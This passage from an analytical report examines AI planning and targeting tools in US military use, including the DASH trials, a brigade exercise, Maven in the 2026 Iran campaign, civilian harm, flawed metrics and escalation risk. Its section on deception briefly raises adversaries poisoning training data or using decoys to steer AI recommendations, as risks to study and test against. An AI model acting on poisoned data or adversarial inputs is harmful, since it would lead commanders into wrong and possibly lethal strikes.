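Supporters of the tools can reply that speed matters less than flexibility. Ohlund told Henley that machines explore many courses of action and crews carry out only some, so that "options remain open as the situation develops."

The DASH 3 scores give some support to the idea that quality matters more. Suppose that every valid plan works, every invalid one fails, and the crew discovers a failure only at the end of the cycle and then starts again. If 48 percent of plans are valid, the crew needs about 2.1 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.48). The average time to a success would be:

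| Share of valid plans | 60-minute cycle | 42-minute cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 125 min | 88 min |
| 97% | 62 min | 43 min |

Better plans alone cut the time in half, while faster planning alone cuts it by 30 percent. The calculation has all the weaknesses of the two scores, and it counts an evaluator's approval as success in battle. Still, it suggests that confirming the 97 percent figure should matter more to the Air Force than reducing drafting time by seconds.

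A crew may also handle more problems at once. In the launcher example, the crew is busy for 35 of the 60 minutes, and the rest is the aircraft's part of the task. The tool cuts the crew's time to 17 minutes, or 22 with the added checking. The crew can then handle about twice as many problems, or 1.6 times as many if it checks the drafts. Both gains are larger than the gain in cycle time. Sochia's account of MASH describes this kind of benefit, with five or six taskings done in the time of one.

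Aircraft and weapons then become the limit. If a unit has two aircraft and each needs an hour per mission, the crew can send out two missions an hour, however many plans it drafts.

### Time saved in an Army exercise

An Army brigade saved time on a different part of the work. The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division trained language models on military doctrine and gave each staff section its own bots, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. The brigade then took these tools to a demanding exercise in Louisiana in April 2026.

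The brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, said the staff did not use AI to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." He thought AI could help test such plans once people had written them. The models were more useful for analyzing the mission and writing orders. The brigade could send a warning order, which tells subordinate units to start preparing, less than half an hour after receiving an order from the division.

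Bell said that battalions normally receive their orders for a defense about when the enemy's scouts arrive. With the AI tools, they had their orders done 72 hours ahead. They used the time to rehearse, build every planned obstacle and then add more. The defense held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots.

Unlike the DASH results, this account describes what the troops did with the time they gained. But it is one commander's view of one exercise, with no comparable brigade that worked without AI. The opposing force might also have failed against a well-led brigade with ordinary orders.

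Bell's experience doesn't contradict the DASH 3 scores, because his staff used general language models with added doctrine, while the DASH companies wrote software for a single decision and arranged the data to suit it. A program that calculates routes from coordinates doesn't need a language model's spatial reasoning. Bell also gave a judgment rather than a test score, so nobody can compare his models with the DASH tools or with newer models. Buyers should still ask whether a language model chooses the routes in a planning tool and, if so, test it on terrain and altitude.

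### AI in the 2026 operations against Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. The campaign's best-known AI system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which crews had also used at Capstone 2025. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

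Maven combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, where image-recognition software marks possible targets. An operator can then compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an algorithm can rank them. This ranking resembles the "match effectors" function in DASH 2.

Much less is public about whole plans. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can draft possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which is unrelated to Maj. Gen. Claude. A source familiar with the model told CBS News that it was mainly used to sift through intelligence reports. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, did not name the tools but said that AI could reduce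 processes that took hours or days to seconds and that people would always decide what to shoot.

Unlike the DASH prototypes, Maven worked on classified networks with live data and served staffs across a theater. DASH 3 also required multi-domain plans, while the public accounts of Maven in Iran mostly describe finding and striking targets. No published account seems to show that a DASH tool was used in the war. The closest parallel is in how some of the software was developed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that developers worked next to the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

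The number of strikes does not show how much the software contributed. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But staffs had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when drafting time mattered less. The comparison of staff sizes is more informative. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a 2003 cell of over 2,000. The Air Force could value that saving in labor even if no attack happened sooner.

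The pace of strikes fell from about 460 targets a day through March 11, by which time US forces had hit more than 5,500, to about 290 a day over the rest of the 38 days. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that the war had revealed the need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. Faster planning cannot supply more targets or munitions, and it may lead forces to use up both sooner.

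Iran's response is also hard to interpret. If the theory is right, Iran should have struggled to react. Its attacks did fall by March 10, drone attacks by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent, according to Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But US forces were bombing launch sites and headquarters throughout. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 2,000 command-and-control sites among the targets. Destroying an enemy's headquarters slows its decisions however long the strike took to plan.

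Opinions differ on whether the US campaign against Iran succeeded. Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). In late November, O'Connor wrote that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) argues that air power failed against Iran even with AI. These judgments are about the whole campaign, which can fail even if a tool matches weapons to targets very well.

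The clearest combat case for speed concerns warnings. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that a small team had used AI to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and send it to cockpits in two to three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), he says his command has data showing that the tool saved many aircraft, though it does not seem to have published them. The claim is believable because a pilot who learns of a missile site can turn away at once, while a drafted plan still needs a decision, orders and a flight.

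### Bad decisions made sooner

Brig. Gen. Jeff Valenzia, who led the Air Force team when Zall was developing the Transformational Model, was among the officials who feared that flawed software would only produce bad decisions sooner. He told FedScoop that no technology would change the outcome if the Air Force did not first understand how to make the decision.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the wrong target, a girls' school in the city of Minab, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Breaking Defense puts the toll at 175 or more. News reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings, so it remains uncertain how much the software contributed.

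A planning tool like DASH might not have caught such an error. If the database lists a school as a military building, a plan to bomb it can still meet every requirement for fuel, weapons and timing. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks it is most important that someone checks the results afterward. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

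Slow decisions can also kill people. When a missile is on its way to an air base, a rough answer within seconds may save lives that a correct answer after the impact can't. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, another hour of checking does little harm. Valenzia's warning therefore applies most to planned attacks on fixed targets. The Air Force could set different time limits for the two cases instead of asking for the fastest possible answer in both.

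### Counting plans and targets

Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares the scoring of AI plans with the body counts of the Vietnam War. Under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated their figures to please superiors, and the figures were a poor guide to the enemy's will to continue. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

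He sees the same danger in COA-GPT, which gains points for each enemy unit it destroys. A plan that goes through a gap and avoids most of the enemy could be better for the campaign but score lower. The score also leaves out damage to civilians and the battle's effect on either side's will to fight.

The comparison fits some DASH figures better than others. The 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 are a count, and a company that knows officials will announce such totals has a reason to produce more. The 97 percent in DASH 3 is an attempt to measure quality, but neither number measures whether a battle would go better. Still, Gallitelli considers the ability to compare dozens of plans a real advantage, since a staff usually has time for only two or three.

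Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, makes a similar criticism of the Iran war, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." He was referring to presidents and generals more than battle managers, but the Air Force encourages the same confusion whenever its publicity for DASH presents producing a list of options faster as an advantage in war.

### Deception and predictable plans

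An opponent can aim its deception at the software. Gallitelli warns of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data an AI system learns from. A decoy is simpler, and faster planning could make it more effective. Suppose the enemy switches on a fake radar for ten minutes. A crew that needs 19 minutes to draft a plan is still drafting when the signal stops, and may become suspicious. A crew with the AI tool can have its orders out seven minutes after identifying the radar, so its aircraft are already on the way by then.

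People fall for decoys too, and software can check a signal against other sensors more consistently than a tired operator can. The greater risk is that a trick which works on one copy of a tool will work on every copy until the developers fix the flaw. Evaluators could measure this risk by having a team of mock enemies study a tool's recommendations for a day and then try to steer them.

The mock enemies might also learn to predict the plans. Imagine two routes to a target, with these chances of success:

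| | Enemy defends the north | Enemy defends the south |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the northern route | 30% | 80% |
| Fly the southern route | 70% | 30% |

A tool that assumes its chosen route will be undefended always recommends the north, because the chance of success there is 80 percent, compared with 70 percent on the other route. Once the enemy notices and defends the north, the chance drops to 30 percent. If the tool instead picks the north at random four times in nine, the chance is about 52 percent whichever route the enemy defends. Software can randomize easily, while people do it badly, so developers can fix this predictability. However, they have to include the enemy's choices in the calculation, and a commander has to accept that the top recommendation came partly from chance.

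The Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) that the tools for exploring courses of action work equally well for the mock enemy. This could expose predictable habits, but it could also teach the Air Force mainly how to beat its own software. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do." He added that nobody really knows how to represent the fog of war in such games, meaning the uncertainty commanders face in battle.

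### Pressure to act early

If each side believes the other can plan an attack within a minute, both may feel they have to act before they understand what is happening. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find out whether a group of aircraft is attacking or exercising. A commander who expects the enemy's first strike within ten minutes will be tempted to order an attack before finding out. The enemy, seeing the preparations, has the same reason to hurry.

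Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in November 2026 that rapid technological advances increase the risks of escalation and miscalculation. Iran is a party to the war and he was arguing its case, but the concern is reasonable. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also warns that as AI tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration to gain speed.

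Time pressure caused disasters before AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A tool that took over some of the crew's work might have given the officers time to recheck the target, but it might also have recommended firing sooner.

Faster planning can let a commander wait longer. In the launcher example, a crew that wants to strike at the 60-minute mark has to start drafting at minute 10 without the tool, but can wait until minute 28 with it. That gives the crew 18 more minutes to find out whether the target is real. But the enemy can't see that the crew is using the time to check, and may still assume the worst. Crews also might not use the extra time, especially if their superiors judge them by how quickly they respond. The Air Force could test whether crews do wait longer by giving them a doubtful target in its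 next trial and recording how long they take to commit to an attack, with and without the software.
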